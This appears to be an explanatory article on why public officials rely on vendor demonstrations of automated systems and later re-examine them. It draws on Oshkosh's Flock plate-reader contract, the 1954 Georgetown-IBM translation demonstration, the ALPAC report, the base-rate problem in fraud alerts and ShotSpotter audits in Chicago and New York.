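# How officials come to question automated systems they were persuaded to adopt

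## What does it mean for officials to re-examine an automated system?

Officials re-examine an automated system when they deliberately reconsider whether they were right to rely on it. An *automated system* here is any software whose scores, alerts, matches, translations or decisions officials rely on, whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or a machine learned them from data. Public bodies use such systems to flag suspicious benefit claims, match faces, translate documents and read number plates. *Officials* are people who decide for a public body whether to buy, use or rely on such a system, including ministers, agency heads, council members, police chiefs and judges. Few of them can inspect the software themselves. They learn what it does from the vendor (the company that sells or runs it), often at a demonstration where the presenter chooses the conditions.

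### Oshkosh, April 2026

The council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, took such a second look within a day of voting. The city's police had used roadside cameras from Flock Safety, an American company, since 2023. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates, checks them against lists of wanted vehicles and stores each sighting for officers to search later. The council had approved agreements with Flock in 2022 and 2025 with little pushback, the local reporter Charniak wrote in *Oshkosh Common Council votes to rescind Flock camera contract* (2026). But on 31 March 2026 about a dozen residents spoke about the cameras, all of them against, and after three hours the council voted 4–3 to postpone the renewal, according to the local radio station WIXX (2026). On 21 April it cut the proposed term from two years to one and then approved the contract 5–2.

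Flock's representatives attended that night to answer questions. Council member Brad Spanbauer asked whether the system created "a heat map of a vehicle's movement" from the many images it held of one searched vehicle. According to Charniak, the answer was "No, that is not available."

The next morning, police staff told their chief, Dean Smith, that it was available. He checked, saw the map, and told the city manager. City staff recommended that the council withdraw its approval, and the council did so that evening, 7–0. It may have acted this quickly partly by luck. The City of Oshkosh's *Public Meeting Details* (2026) lists a special meeting that evening under the title of an unrelated matter, so the council was probably due to meet anyway.

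Each camera takes a still picture of a passing car and records the plate, the time and the place. The disputed function lets an officer search for one plate and see that car's stored sightings, which a mapping tool lays out by camera. Council member Joe Stephenson told the television station NBC 26 that one could see "which camera someone's going by most frequently". Flock's chief communications officer, Josh Thomas, confirmed to the station that the tool exists and covers the 30 days for which the company keeps the data.

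Thomas denied that anyone had tried to mislead. He told WFRV, another local station, that the representative thought the question was whether the system can track people, and that the answer to that was "categorically" no. He said the cameras take pictures at fixed points and cannot identify a driver. The company called the affair "one small misconception" in a two-hour meeting and complained that the city had given it no chance to clear up the confusion.

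The company's explanation has some merit. Two dozen cameras do not record a journey, and a map of sightings shows much less than a tracking device would. Even the ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, a hostile account by a civil liberties group, reports that the representative denied a heat map "of an individual's movement", which fits the company's explanation better than the wording in the local reports. The representatives may well have said both. But according to the local reporters, the question was about a vehicle, and specifically about combining single pictures into a map. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026), posted weeks earlier, had also claimed that its license plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people". That claim is defensible only on a narrow meaning of "track", and a council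 member has no way of knowing which meaning the vendor has in mind.

Smith called the answer a misrepresentation but would not speculate on whether it was a lie or a mistake. Several council members were less careful. The distinction hardly mattered for the decision now in front of them, since their earlier vote had been based on a false premise either way.

The correct answer was already available on the city's own screens, but the people voting had asked the vendor. Oshkosh police had been running the system for about three years, and someone on the staff knew about the map well enough to raise it by the following morning. Smith had spoken in favor of the cameras at the Tuesday meeting, and he brought the error to the council only after his staff pointed it out.

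### What officials can be in doubt about

Officials who begin to distrust a system may doubt that it works as claimed, or suspect that it does more than the vendor disclosed or that people are not using it as they promised to. Officials often have these doubts at the same time and confuse them in heated meetings, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

Officials can re-examine a system's performance, for example. Smith had told the council that Oshkosh clears more of its crimes than the national average, "in part due to our license plate readers", as NBC 26 reported. The cameras may have helped, but a city can beat the national average for many reasons, and one can't tell from the figure alone how much the cameras contributed. It would be more useful to compare Oshkosh's clearance rate with its rate before 2023, or with the rates of similar towns without cameras. The arrest of a murder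 suspect, which Flock raised repeatedly in its defence, is better evidence that the readers sometimes help, but it doesn't show how often they do, or how often they send an officer after the wrong car.

In Whitewater, also in Wisconsin, the city's council memo *Flock Safety Information* (2026) lists "perceived inaccuracies" in the data among the concerns officials had been hearing. The council's packet included a reply from Flock. Even a true reply from a vendor can't replace independent validation, in which people who neither built nor sold the system test it on cases like those it will meet in use.

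Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, such as how often a car flagged by a plate reader really is the wanted one. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present, such as the share of passing cars that are on a wanted list. When the base rate is very low, even a system that seldom errs can produce alerts that are mostly wrong.

Good performance does not resolve concerns about a hidden capability. If anything, it adds to them, since a map of someone's habitual routes is more intrusive the better it works. Flock answered the complaint about the map by pointing to the captured suspect, but Spanbauer had not asked whether the system was useful. Thomas said that dozens of courts had found that the readers do not reveal a "pattern of life", but such rulings do not establish whether the software has a mapping tool, which is what the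 council wanted to know.

A capability hidden in one vendor's product may be advertised in another's. Motorola Solutions' brochure for *Vigilant PlateSearch*, a rival to Flock, advertises a heat map by time of day and day of the week to help officers work out when a vehicle is likely to be at a place. A city that left Flock over the map could easily have bought another one from a competitor, knowing that it was included.

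Officials can also re-examine how a system is used. The public body, rather than the vendor, usually makes the promises about use, and testing the software will not show whether officers keep them. Smith told the Oshkosh council that his department did not share data with federal law enforcement. Jacob Amos, one of the two members who voted no on 21 April, was worried about the police department's own policies on who could see the data and how long it was kept, according to the radio station WHBY. His concern did not depend on Flock having said anything false, so a truthful answer about heat maps would not have changed his position.

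Elsewhere in Wisconsin such worries had some basis. The Waukesha County sheriff's department had stated that it did not use Flock for general surveillance or traffic enforcement, yet the Wisconsin Examiner found "surveillance" and "traffic offense" among the reasons its officers had entered for their searches. Because a logged reason is only a word or two typed into a box, these entries are evidence that the department broke its promise, but not quite proof. In Menasha, near Oshkosh, a former police officer misused the system without relying on any defect in it, and a court sentenced him to probation and six months in jail, according to NBC 26's *Menasha Common Council votes to terminate contract with Flock Safety*.

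In practice, these questions differ in what it takes to answer them. Smith answered the one about the map in a morning by looking at a screen. Checking whether officers follow the rules requires search logs and someone with the time and authority to read them. Finding out whether the cameras reduce or solve crime requires a comparison over months or years. A council under pressure might understandably base its decision on the question it can answer the same day.

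### A second look can end in several ways

Re-examining an automated system can end in withdrawal, the decision to stop using it. Officials may also repair the system or the rules around it, restrict it to fewer purposes, or renew it with better reasons than they had before. Counting only cancelled contracts would miss the re-examinations that end in these other ways. Green Bay, for example, kept its Flock cameras and updated its policies on them, and the mayor of Oshkosh, Matt Mugerauer, has held this up as the example to follow.

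Officials can renew or drop a system without re-examining it, for instance when money runs out and they let it go. When the Oshkosh council moved in November 2026 to ban plate readers, council member Paul Esslinger objected that the vote was "political posturing" because the 2027 budget had no money for any such cameras. If the cameras had lapsed for lack of funds, the city would still have ended up without them, but the council would have made no judgement about the technology.

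The council's re-examination on 22 April was rather narrow. It asked whether it could still rely on what Flock had told it, and decided that it could not. Mugerauer and Esslinger both said they still thought the technology was a good tool for public safety, but voted to rescind anyway. Smith said his officers still believed in "this type of technology", and members expected to talk to other vendors soon. Grand Chute, a nearby town, made such a switch, ending its Flock contract and signing with the rival firm Axon. MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026) describes a growing list of places that have taken their cameras down.

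In Oshkosh, officials' questions about license plate readers broadened over several months. In June the city planned a commission of police, residents, IT staff and an outside cybersecurity expert to make recommendations before the department approached new vendors, according to WTAQ's *Oshkosh looking into new license plate-reading cameras after ending Flock contract* (2026). Smith later dropped the plan, preferring to wait for state legislation. In October Deputy Mayor Karl Buelow proposed requiring the council's consent for any investigative use of plate readers by staff, along with a written policy on purposes, safeguards and governance. The council postponed the vote, and several members wanted something stronger, according to Charniak's *Oshkosh considers resolution on ALPR camera limits as debate over technology continues* (2026). In November the council voted 5–2 to ban the technology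 except for parking enforcement and controlling access to areas, according to NBC 26's *Oshkosh Common Council bans automated license plate reader cameras*.

On 21 April Buelow said he was "convinced that Oshkosh is safer today" because of the cameras. The next day he apologised for his vote and for the weight he had given to parts of the question, and by the autumn he had written the ban. One false answer about one company's software is weak evidence against every plate reader on the market, and a ban based only on that would look like an overreaction. He gave a better reason in October, quoted in NBC 26's *Oshkosh weighs resolution for permanent ban on license plate readers*, which was that the city should first "build a record that we can then judge the technology on". By that reasoning, the council was partly at fault in April, because it had been voting without such a record since 2022.

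### How a public body comes to own a system

A purchase usually starts with a statement of need, followed by a solicitation, a demonstration, a contract, a period of use and a decision on renewal. Different people decide at each stage, and those who vote often see less of the product than the others do.

The department that will use the system normally identifies the need for it. In December 2023, the Whitewater police asked the council for nine more plate readers on a two-year contract. The request, the City of Whitewater's *Flock Safety LPR Camera System* (2023), already named the brand and promised "a major improvement in our investigative capabilities".

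In a solicitation, the public body publishes what it wants and invites vendors to compete. Purchasing staff run the process, and people from the department generally judge the offers. Some purchases skip this step because the body buys from a single vendor or joins a contract that another body has already negotiated. Vendors give demonstrations mainly to staff and sometimes to elected members, and these may lead to a trial on the street. In Addison, Texas, for example, the council authorised a pilot of plate readers in 2018, expanded the network in 2021 and approved a switch to Flock in 2025. But a trial can also bypass the people who are supposed to decide. In Appleton, Wisconsin, two council members began drafting a surveillance policy in the spring of 2026 to close what one of them, Denise Fenton, called a "loophole about these trials". She told Civic Media (2026) that the police need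 the council's approval even to apply for a grant.

Elected members most often get a formal vote on an automated system through its contract, but that vote doesn't always give them control over the system. In Norwalk, Connecticut, two committees approved a five-year, $5.5 million agreement with Axon before it went to the full council. Norwalk Current's *Finance committee advances $5.5M police tech contract* lists plate readers, Tasers, body cameras, virtual reality training and drones in the agreement. A member with doubts about only the plate readers would have to amend the package or vote against all of it. In Milwaukee, it is unclear whether the council could cancel a Flock agreement, because state law gives the police chief almost complete control over the department's spending, as Urban Milwaukee's *Council Says Mayor’s Flock Changes Don’t Settle Debate* explains.

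Once the system is in use, officers, their supervisors and the vendor decide who searches for what and how long the data is kept. Elected members may hear nothing more until the contract is up for renewal and they have to consider the system again. By then the department depends on it and has successes to report, and its staff know things about the product that nobody knew at the first vote. The Oshkosh council had approved Flock's cameras twice before Spanbauer asked about the map.

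## Why do demonstrations and expert assurances persuade officials?

The Oshkosh council had approved Flock's cameras largely on the word of the vendor and the police. This was not unusual, since officials who buy software have to rely on somebody. What a vendor shows them is usually real, in that the program does translate the sentence or the camera does read the plate. But officials don't see how the presenter chose that sentence or plate, so they can't tell how typical the success is.

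In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the cases, such as which documents a translation program translates or which cars a plate reader scans. The presenter also controls the conditions, so the plates are clean, the light is good and the operator has practised. The presenter leaves out anything that failed in rehearsal. Officials in the audience then assume that the system will do as well on their own documents or streets, though the presenter may never say so or even believe it.

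Suppose a translation program handles 60 percent of an agency's documents properly. If the agency's staff drew ten documents at random, the program would get all ten right only about once in 165 tries (0.6 to the tenth power is roughly 0.006). A perfect score on a random draw would therefore be good evidence that the program's success rate was above 60 percent. But a vendor who tries thirty documents beforehand and brings ten that worked will show a perfect score whether the program's real success rate is 60 percent or 95. The audience learns that the program can translate those ten documents, but learns almost nothing about how well it would handle others.

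An expert's assurance works in a similar way, except that the official doesn't see the ten documents. The official can't check the expert's reasoning and so relies on the expert's reputation, as a judge may with an expert witness. The expert has also chosen what to mention.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, journalists came to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. The next morning, the *New York Times* carried the story on its front page. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004) that an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences in Latin letters, and the machine printed the English almost at once. One of the translations was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

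Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, the man behind the demonstration, had been Eisenhower's personal interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back an enthusiast, convinced that the field needed to show the public something that worked. His expertise was in human interpreting, though, and nobody yet had experience of making a computer translate.

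The program had a vocabulary of about 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, with code numbers attached. When the program reached certain codes, it checked the codes of a neighbouring entry to decide which English word to print and whether to reverse the order. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the next entry was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

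Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin, the linguist who worked out the rules, also chose the sentences. They included no negatives, questions or sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the", which makes it hard to program a computer to insert it in the right places, so they chose sentences whose English translations rarely needed it. Garvin put the common verb forms into the dictionary whole so that the program didn't have to analyse them. Before anyone programmed the computer, the team had people who knew no Russian work through the rules by hand, using cards. By January there can't have been much doubt about what the machine would print.

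Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". About twenty dealt with other subjects, including law, politics and military affairs, and the journalists much preferred these. Yet Hutchins concludes that the dictionary entries and codes for these general sentences were useful only for the demonstration, whereas with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns.

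Hutchins thinks the demonstration was not a fraud, and he seems to be right. The program ran, and it produced the English by applying its rules. The team didn't need to conceal any failures from the press, because it had prevented them by writing the dictionary to fit the sentences.

The team didn't hide how small the system was, either. All the newspaper reports recognised it, and the *New York Herald Tribune* mentioned the "250-word vocabulary" in its opening sentence, as Hutchins notes. Neil Macdonald, writing in a computing magazine, compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk and warned that a vast amount of work remained. But readers who learn that a system has a 250-word vocabulary will naturally suppose that it needs more words. One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Dostert forecast that machine translation in important fields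 might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three, years".

The small vocabulary was a lesser problem than the rules, which looked only at adjacent items and chose between only two meanings. Ordinary Russian prose often needs more than that. When Georgetown set up a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Telling an audience how small a system is doesn't help much unless they also learn whether expanding it is routine work or an unsolved problem.

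Hutchins believes that the publicity made American sponsors more generous and less questioning than they should have been. But Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration, when the National Science Foundation gave it a grant using CIA funds. By then Soviet researchers had read about the New York demonstration and built a similar system, and their interest seemed at the time to have prompted the grant. Dostert was also a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The demonstration helped, but Cold War rivalry and personal connections probably mattered as much.

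### Experiments and displays of virtuosity

In 1988 Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, drew a distinction between experiments and displays of virtuosity that fits the New York event well. People run an experiment when they don't know what will happen, and even specialists may disagree afterwards about what did. In a display of virtuosity, the performer shows an audience their mastery of something they have rehearsed and whose outcome they know. Spectators can easily mistake a display for an experiment and credit it as a test that the system might have failed.

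One of Collins's cases was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB). The board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers, or flasks, and newspapers had run alarming stories about these trains passing through residential areas. On 17 July 1984, a driverless 140-ton locomotive pulling three carriages hit one of the flasks at 100 miles an hour on a test track in Leicestershire. According to RAIL magazine, there was a grandstand, and 1,500 invited guests and a great many journalists attended. The engineers had pressurised the flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and it lost only 0.29, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020).

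The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, explained that the public would not take the experts' word for it and had wanted "to see you actually do it". *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2009) quotes him as adding that nothing would convince people who were not convinced by this. CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure available to guests, openly described the crash as a display, which the board had arranged "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. The engineers had good reason to expect that the flask would hold, because the crash came near the end of a four-year, £4 million programme in which they had carried out over a hundred tests on models, components and other pieces and had dropped a full-sized flask.

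The board may well have been right about its flasks, since a hundred tests are decent evidence. But the spectators hadn't seen those tests. They saw one flask survive one kind of collision, which doesn't show how it would fare in a long fire or on a lorry on a busy road, a danger that the writer in RAIL magazine says nobody seemed to consider. They would have seen the same thing if the board had skipped the research and been lucky, so it can be impossible to tell a sound product from a poor one by watching a demonstration, even an honest one.

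Collins's distinction rests on close studies of a few cases. Collins and Pinch compare the flask case with a public trial of anti-misting kerosene, an aircraft fuel intended to make fires after a crash less likely. Such studies are useful for showing how an organisation stages a display and what the staging leaves out, but they can't show how many spectators changed their minds, or for how long.

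### The people who doubt least

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins borrows the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe a more general pattern. The further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them. Scientists close to an experiment know how much skill it took and how long people could argue about whether it was done properly. Outsiders see the result but not the argument, so they can end up more certain than the scientists who produced it.

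Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people who doubt a technology least are those who are committed to it and use its engineers' findings but have no part in producing them. The engineers have doubts because they know how uncertain their measurements are. People who distrust the organisation behind the technology, or who favour a rival one, have doubts too. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, where the committed users of the findings fall, and MacKenzie named this dip the certainty trough.

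MacKenzie had arrived at the idea by studying a single technology, the guidance of strategic ballistic missiles, in *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993; first published in 1990). This is an unusual case, because nobody has fired such missiles in the nuclear war they are meant for, and everyone outside the laboratories has to take their accuracy on trust to some degree. The later chapter draws on several pieces of research, but its curve is only schematic. It doesn't show how much surer a programme's manager will be than its engineers, and other technologies may not produce the same shape.

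Machine translation fits the pattern fairly well. Other researchers dismissed the New York demonstration and disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers. Dostert, who led the project, claimed a year later that it had achieved "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". Garvin, who had devised the rules, was much more modest and listed their limitations one by one. But he was writing in 1967, after a decade of disappointment, so hindsight might explain his modesty just as well as his closeness to the work.

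The certainty trough probably explains what happens after a purchase better than it explains the purchase itself. A council member watching a first demonstration hasn't committed to anything yet, but the head of the department that wants the system often has, and the council will ask that person for advice. In Oshkosh, the police chief vouched for the cameras, while his staff knew about the map. None of them had built the software, so the example doesn't quite fit MacKenzie's account, but again the person who worked less directly with the system was more confident in it.

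### The sponsors ask for a comparison

The agencies that funded machine translation grew increasingly concerned about the lack of progress (Hutchins 2014). In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

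The committee examined how the systems translated ordinary scientific text that nobody had prepared for them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. One system gave several English words where it couldn't narrow the translation to one, so seeds came from "higher/superior/supreme plants/vegetables". Another, essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

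The committee judged quality partly by a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers of physics papers in raw machine translation were 10 percent less accurate than readers of a human translation, took 21 percent longer and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. Postediting, in which a person corrects the machine's draft, reduced these gaps to 3, 11 and 13 percent. In the earth sciences, however, it hardly improved comprehension. Readers of the raw output scored 25 percent lower than readers of human translations, and readers of the corrected version scored 23 percent lower.

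To assess speed, the committee looked at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran a translation machine and employed people to correct its output. An average document took 109 days. Outside contractors usually needed 65 days plus a little over a day for every thousand words, and the government's Joint Publications Research Service, which used freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The division's delays came from queues rather than from the computer. Documents waited to be corrected and to have their text, figures and equations assembled, and a demonstration of the translating machine would not have shown those steps.

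The costs were less one-sided than people later remembered. The Air Force's corrected machine translation cost $36 per thousand Russian words, roughly the same as its own human translators at $40 and contractors at $33. The Joint Publications Research Service charged only $16, but that was per thousand English words. An English translation tends to be longer than the Russian original, so the real gap was somewhat narrower. Hutchins (2014) sums up the committee's verdict as slower, less accurate and twice as expensive, but machine translation was "twice as expensive" only when compared with the cheapest human service.

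ALPAC also asked whether anyone needed the machines, a question the audience in New York had had little reason to ask. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC said it was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend heavily on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry".

The ALPAC report concluded in 1966 that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect, after the government had spent some $20 million in ten years. It recommended work on evaluating and speeding up human translation and on machine aids for translators. In a statement printed with the report, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, also asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language. He argued that this research had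 to be done on a large scale because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the quality was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical, but objects to how it made its case. It considered only the needs of American government agencies and scientists reading Russian, and ignored businesses and other languages. The $20 million included payments for conferences, for the committee itself and, he suspects, for a good deal of computer equipment, so the true figure for American research may have been $12 or $13 million. When 22 translators tried postediting, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the committee quoted at length a translator who had hated it. Someone who only wants to know whether an article is worth reading can put up with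 mistranslations, and Hutchins (2014) adds that the disappointing output still met many recipients' need for quick information.

Hutchins's main objection concerns the 1954 demonstration in New York. The committee printed a dozen sentences from it after samples from the 1960s and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this a major flaw because it compared general systems, two of them still experimental, with a showpiece that handled only the sentences its makers had chosen. He is right if the committee meant to suggest that the field had gone backwards. But ALPAC also said that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". That seems a fair description of the demonstration's effect on its audience, and Hutchins himself says much the same about the expectations it raised.

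According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Some projects continued, though, and Georgetown's had already lost its funding in 1963. The sponsors were agencies with scientists on their staff, and they took almost eight years from the first grant to the committee's first meeting.

### Sales demonstrations in seven American cities

A city that wants a chatbot has no expert committee like ALPAC to advise it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024, about how their cities buy AI. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop such systems themselves. Employees learned what AI could be used for partly from sales representatives, who had considerable influence and did much of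 this teaching through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches.

In a formal competition, the demonstration tends to come late. One procurement specialist described a process in which about ten employees scored the written proposals, then invited their top three candidates to give a live demonstration. Cities often adopt cheap or free products without a competition. When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, cities also had to sign before they could use it. In such cases, a demonstration may be all that anyone in the city sees of the product before committing to it.

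One interview participant's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give people false information. The risks of inaccuracy were "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Seeing a chatbot answer a prepared question fluently would not have prompted the team to ask about them, and Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors who gave basic information only when asked.

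The employees had trouble asking questions, partly because they didn't know what to ask and partly because their review procedures came from ordinary software purchases. Reviewers checked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems, and they generally assumed it worked. This is fairly reasonable for a payroll program, since a wrong sum is a fault the vendor has to fix, but a chatbot can run as its makers intended and still tell a resident the wrong deadline.

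Asking vendors for information did not always help, because they often refused to answer, saying the information was proprietary. The performance figures they did provide came from their own data, which made products hard to compare. Written disclosures are also of limited use to a city that can't judge the figures in them. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy manager in a large city, said that her department asked vendors for statistical measures of performance but couldn't tell whether the numbers were good.

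Some cities did better. Rebecca, a data officer whose city required a review of every AI purchase, rejected a vendor that said basic performance information was proprietary. Another vendor disclosed where its drone technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote rules barring the drones from those settings. Employees who felt able to refuse a purchase generally had real authority over it.

The study is small, and its sample is mostly large cities. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this resulted from starting with their own professional contacts and asking participants to introduce others. Seven of the eight cities they invited agreed to take part. The interviewees worked mainly in technology departments, and the researchers did not interview vendors or residents. They asked about past purchases rather than observing demonstrations, and they don't say how many of the 19 had learned about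 AI from sales staff. The chatbot story comes from one person. The study is therefore good evidence that these things happen, but it can't reliably show how often.

Smaller cities may well be worse off, since employees from smaller cities in the sample were less likely to know where to find help and felt overwhelmed by the hype. The study also leaves out elected officials. The interviewees oversee these purchases for their cities, and several were unsure what to ask a vendor. A council member who first sees the product on the night of the vote is unlikely to be better prepared.

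## What does use reveal that a presentation does not?

The privacy manager couldn't tell whether a vendor's performance figures were good, which is harder to judge than it may sound. Even when a vendor reports a figure honestly, the same software can do far worse on a city's own cases.

### Right 94 percent of the time, or 7

Suppose a tool catches 80 percent of fraudulent benefit claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. For a presentation, the vendor runs it on 500 fraudulent claims and 500 honest ones. An agency then buys the tool and runs it on 100,000 claims, of which 0.5 percent are fraudulent.

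| | In the presentation | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 99,500 |
| Frauds caught (80%) | 400 | 400 |
| Honest claims flagged (5%) | 25 | 4,975 |
| Total alerts | 425 | 5,375 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 94% | 7% |

Both columns describe the same tool, which catches 400 of 500 frauds each time. But the vendor tested it on 500 honest claims, while the agency runs it on 99,500, and wrongly flagging 5 percent of those produces nearly 5,000 false alarms. Precision depends on the base rate of fraud as well as on the software, and the vendor set that rate at 50 percent by choosing the claims.

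Odds give the same answer more quickly. The tool is 16 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (80 percent against 5 percent), so an alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 16. In the presentation, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 16 to 1, which is a 94 percent chance of fraud. In use, they start at 1 to 199 and end at 16 to 199, which is a 7 percent chance. For half the alerts to be right in use, the tool would have to flag only about 0.4 percent of honest claims, instead of the present 5 percent.

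The vendor may not have meant to mislead anyone. A random thousand claims would contain about five frauds, too few to measure how many the tool catches, so testers have a good reason to add more. The 80 percent and 5 percent figures should carry over to the agency's claims if those resemble the test claims. The 94 percent figure won't, but an agency that knows its own fraud rate can calculate the correct figure before buying the tool.

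A tool with a precision of 7 percent can still be worth using. An investigator who picks claims at random will find one fraud in 200, whereas one who follows the alerts will find about one in 13. That improvement is useful if checking a claim takes five minutes, but the tool is much harder to justify if the agency stops people's payments based on an alert, or if police send armed officers to a street after each one.

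### ShotSpotter in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter detects gunfire with microphones placed around a city. An algorithm picks out bangs that resemble gunshots and calculates where each came from, using the times and angles at which the sound reached several sensors. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The employee's main job is to filter out other noises, especially fireworks, which the company acknowledges can set off the sensors.

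The company, now called SoundThinking, claims that it does this well. When it announced a new contract with the New York police, SoundThinking (2025) gave its average monthly accuracy in the city in 2024 as 94 percent, above the 90 percent that the contract required. The figure happens to match the one in the worked example, but it isn't a measure of precision. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, which the city's financial watchdog published in 2024, sets out the contract's formula:

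alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise this score because each one counts as an alert sent. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two. It scored 84 percent (102 divided by 122) and fell short of its target. If its reviewers had also mistaken 100 firecrackers for gunshots that month, it would have scored 91 percent (202 divided by 222) and met its target.

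The formula also counts every alert, confirmed or not, but counts a missed shooting only if the police confirmed it in some other way. If the police had confirmed a fifth of those 102 alerts, the highest share the auditors found in any month they sampled, the system would have caught about 20 confirmed shootings in Manhattan and missed 20.

The auditors found that police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the sampled months of 2022 and 2023. Police counted a shooting as confirmed if they had a shell casing, a video, a witness, a victim or even a 911 call about it. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, attributed 47 to other causes, such as firecrackers, and could not tell whether the other 771 were shootings. Officers spent about 427 hours investigating the alerts they didn't confirm, assuming only one officer responded to each.

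Chicago's independent Office of Inspector General had found something similar three years earlier. Its report *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related offence after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. Excluding some 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 percent. Only 2.1 percent of alerts matched a record of officers stopping someone. The inspector general made no recommendations but, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*, said the police "should be able to demonstrate the benefit" of the technology if they kept investing in it.

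The company said the New York audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The New York police made the argument in more detail, saying that officers can arrive after real gunfire and find nothing, and that later investigation may confirm a shooting that the first patrol could not.

The police were right that an unconfirmed alert can still be real gunfire, because a shooter can drive away and a revolver doesn't eject its casings. If all 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 were false, ShotSpotter's precision that month was 13 percent, and if all of them were real gunfire, it was 95 percent. Percentages like Chicago's 9 and New York's 13 are therefore minimums, though people often quote them as the precision itself. Brad Lander, the comptroller whose office did the audit, later said that ShotSpotter sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of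 the time", although his auditors had established that for only 5 percent of that month's alerts.

But the argument doesn't help the police much, because it also means they can't say how often the alerts are right. They don't track whether unconfirmed alerts are later found to have been shootings. Someone could narrow the uncertainty by firing guns and setting off firecrackers at known times and places and recording which produced alerts.

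Chicago installed an early gunshot detection system in 2003 but later gave it up, judging it "too expensive and ineffective", according to a news story that the inspector general cites. In 2012 it tried ShotSpotter, which the police superintendent at the time said had improved "dramatically". In 2018 it signed a three-year, $33 million contract. It did not hold its own competition, but adopted a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had negotiated. Chicago extended its contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general published anything about it.

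Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his campaign to end the contract, and he shut the system down in September 2024. The council had passed an ordinance to keep it, which he called unenforceable, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. He also promised a replacement. The city asked for proposals in February 2025 and received nine bids, including one from SoundThinking. According to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025), the city wanted a system that could report an incident's position within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy". Unless the city defines accuracy more precisely, it could end up with a formula like New York's.

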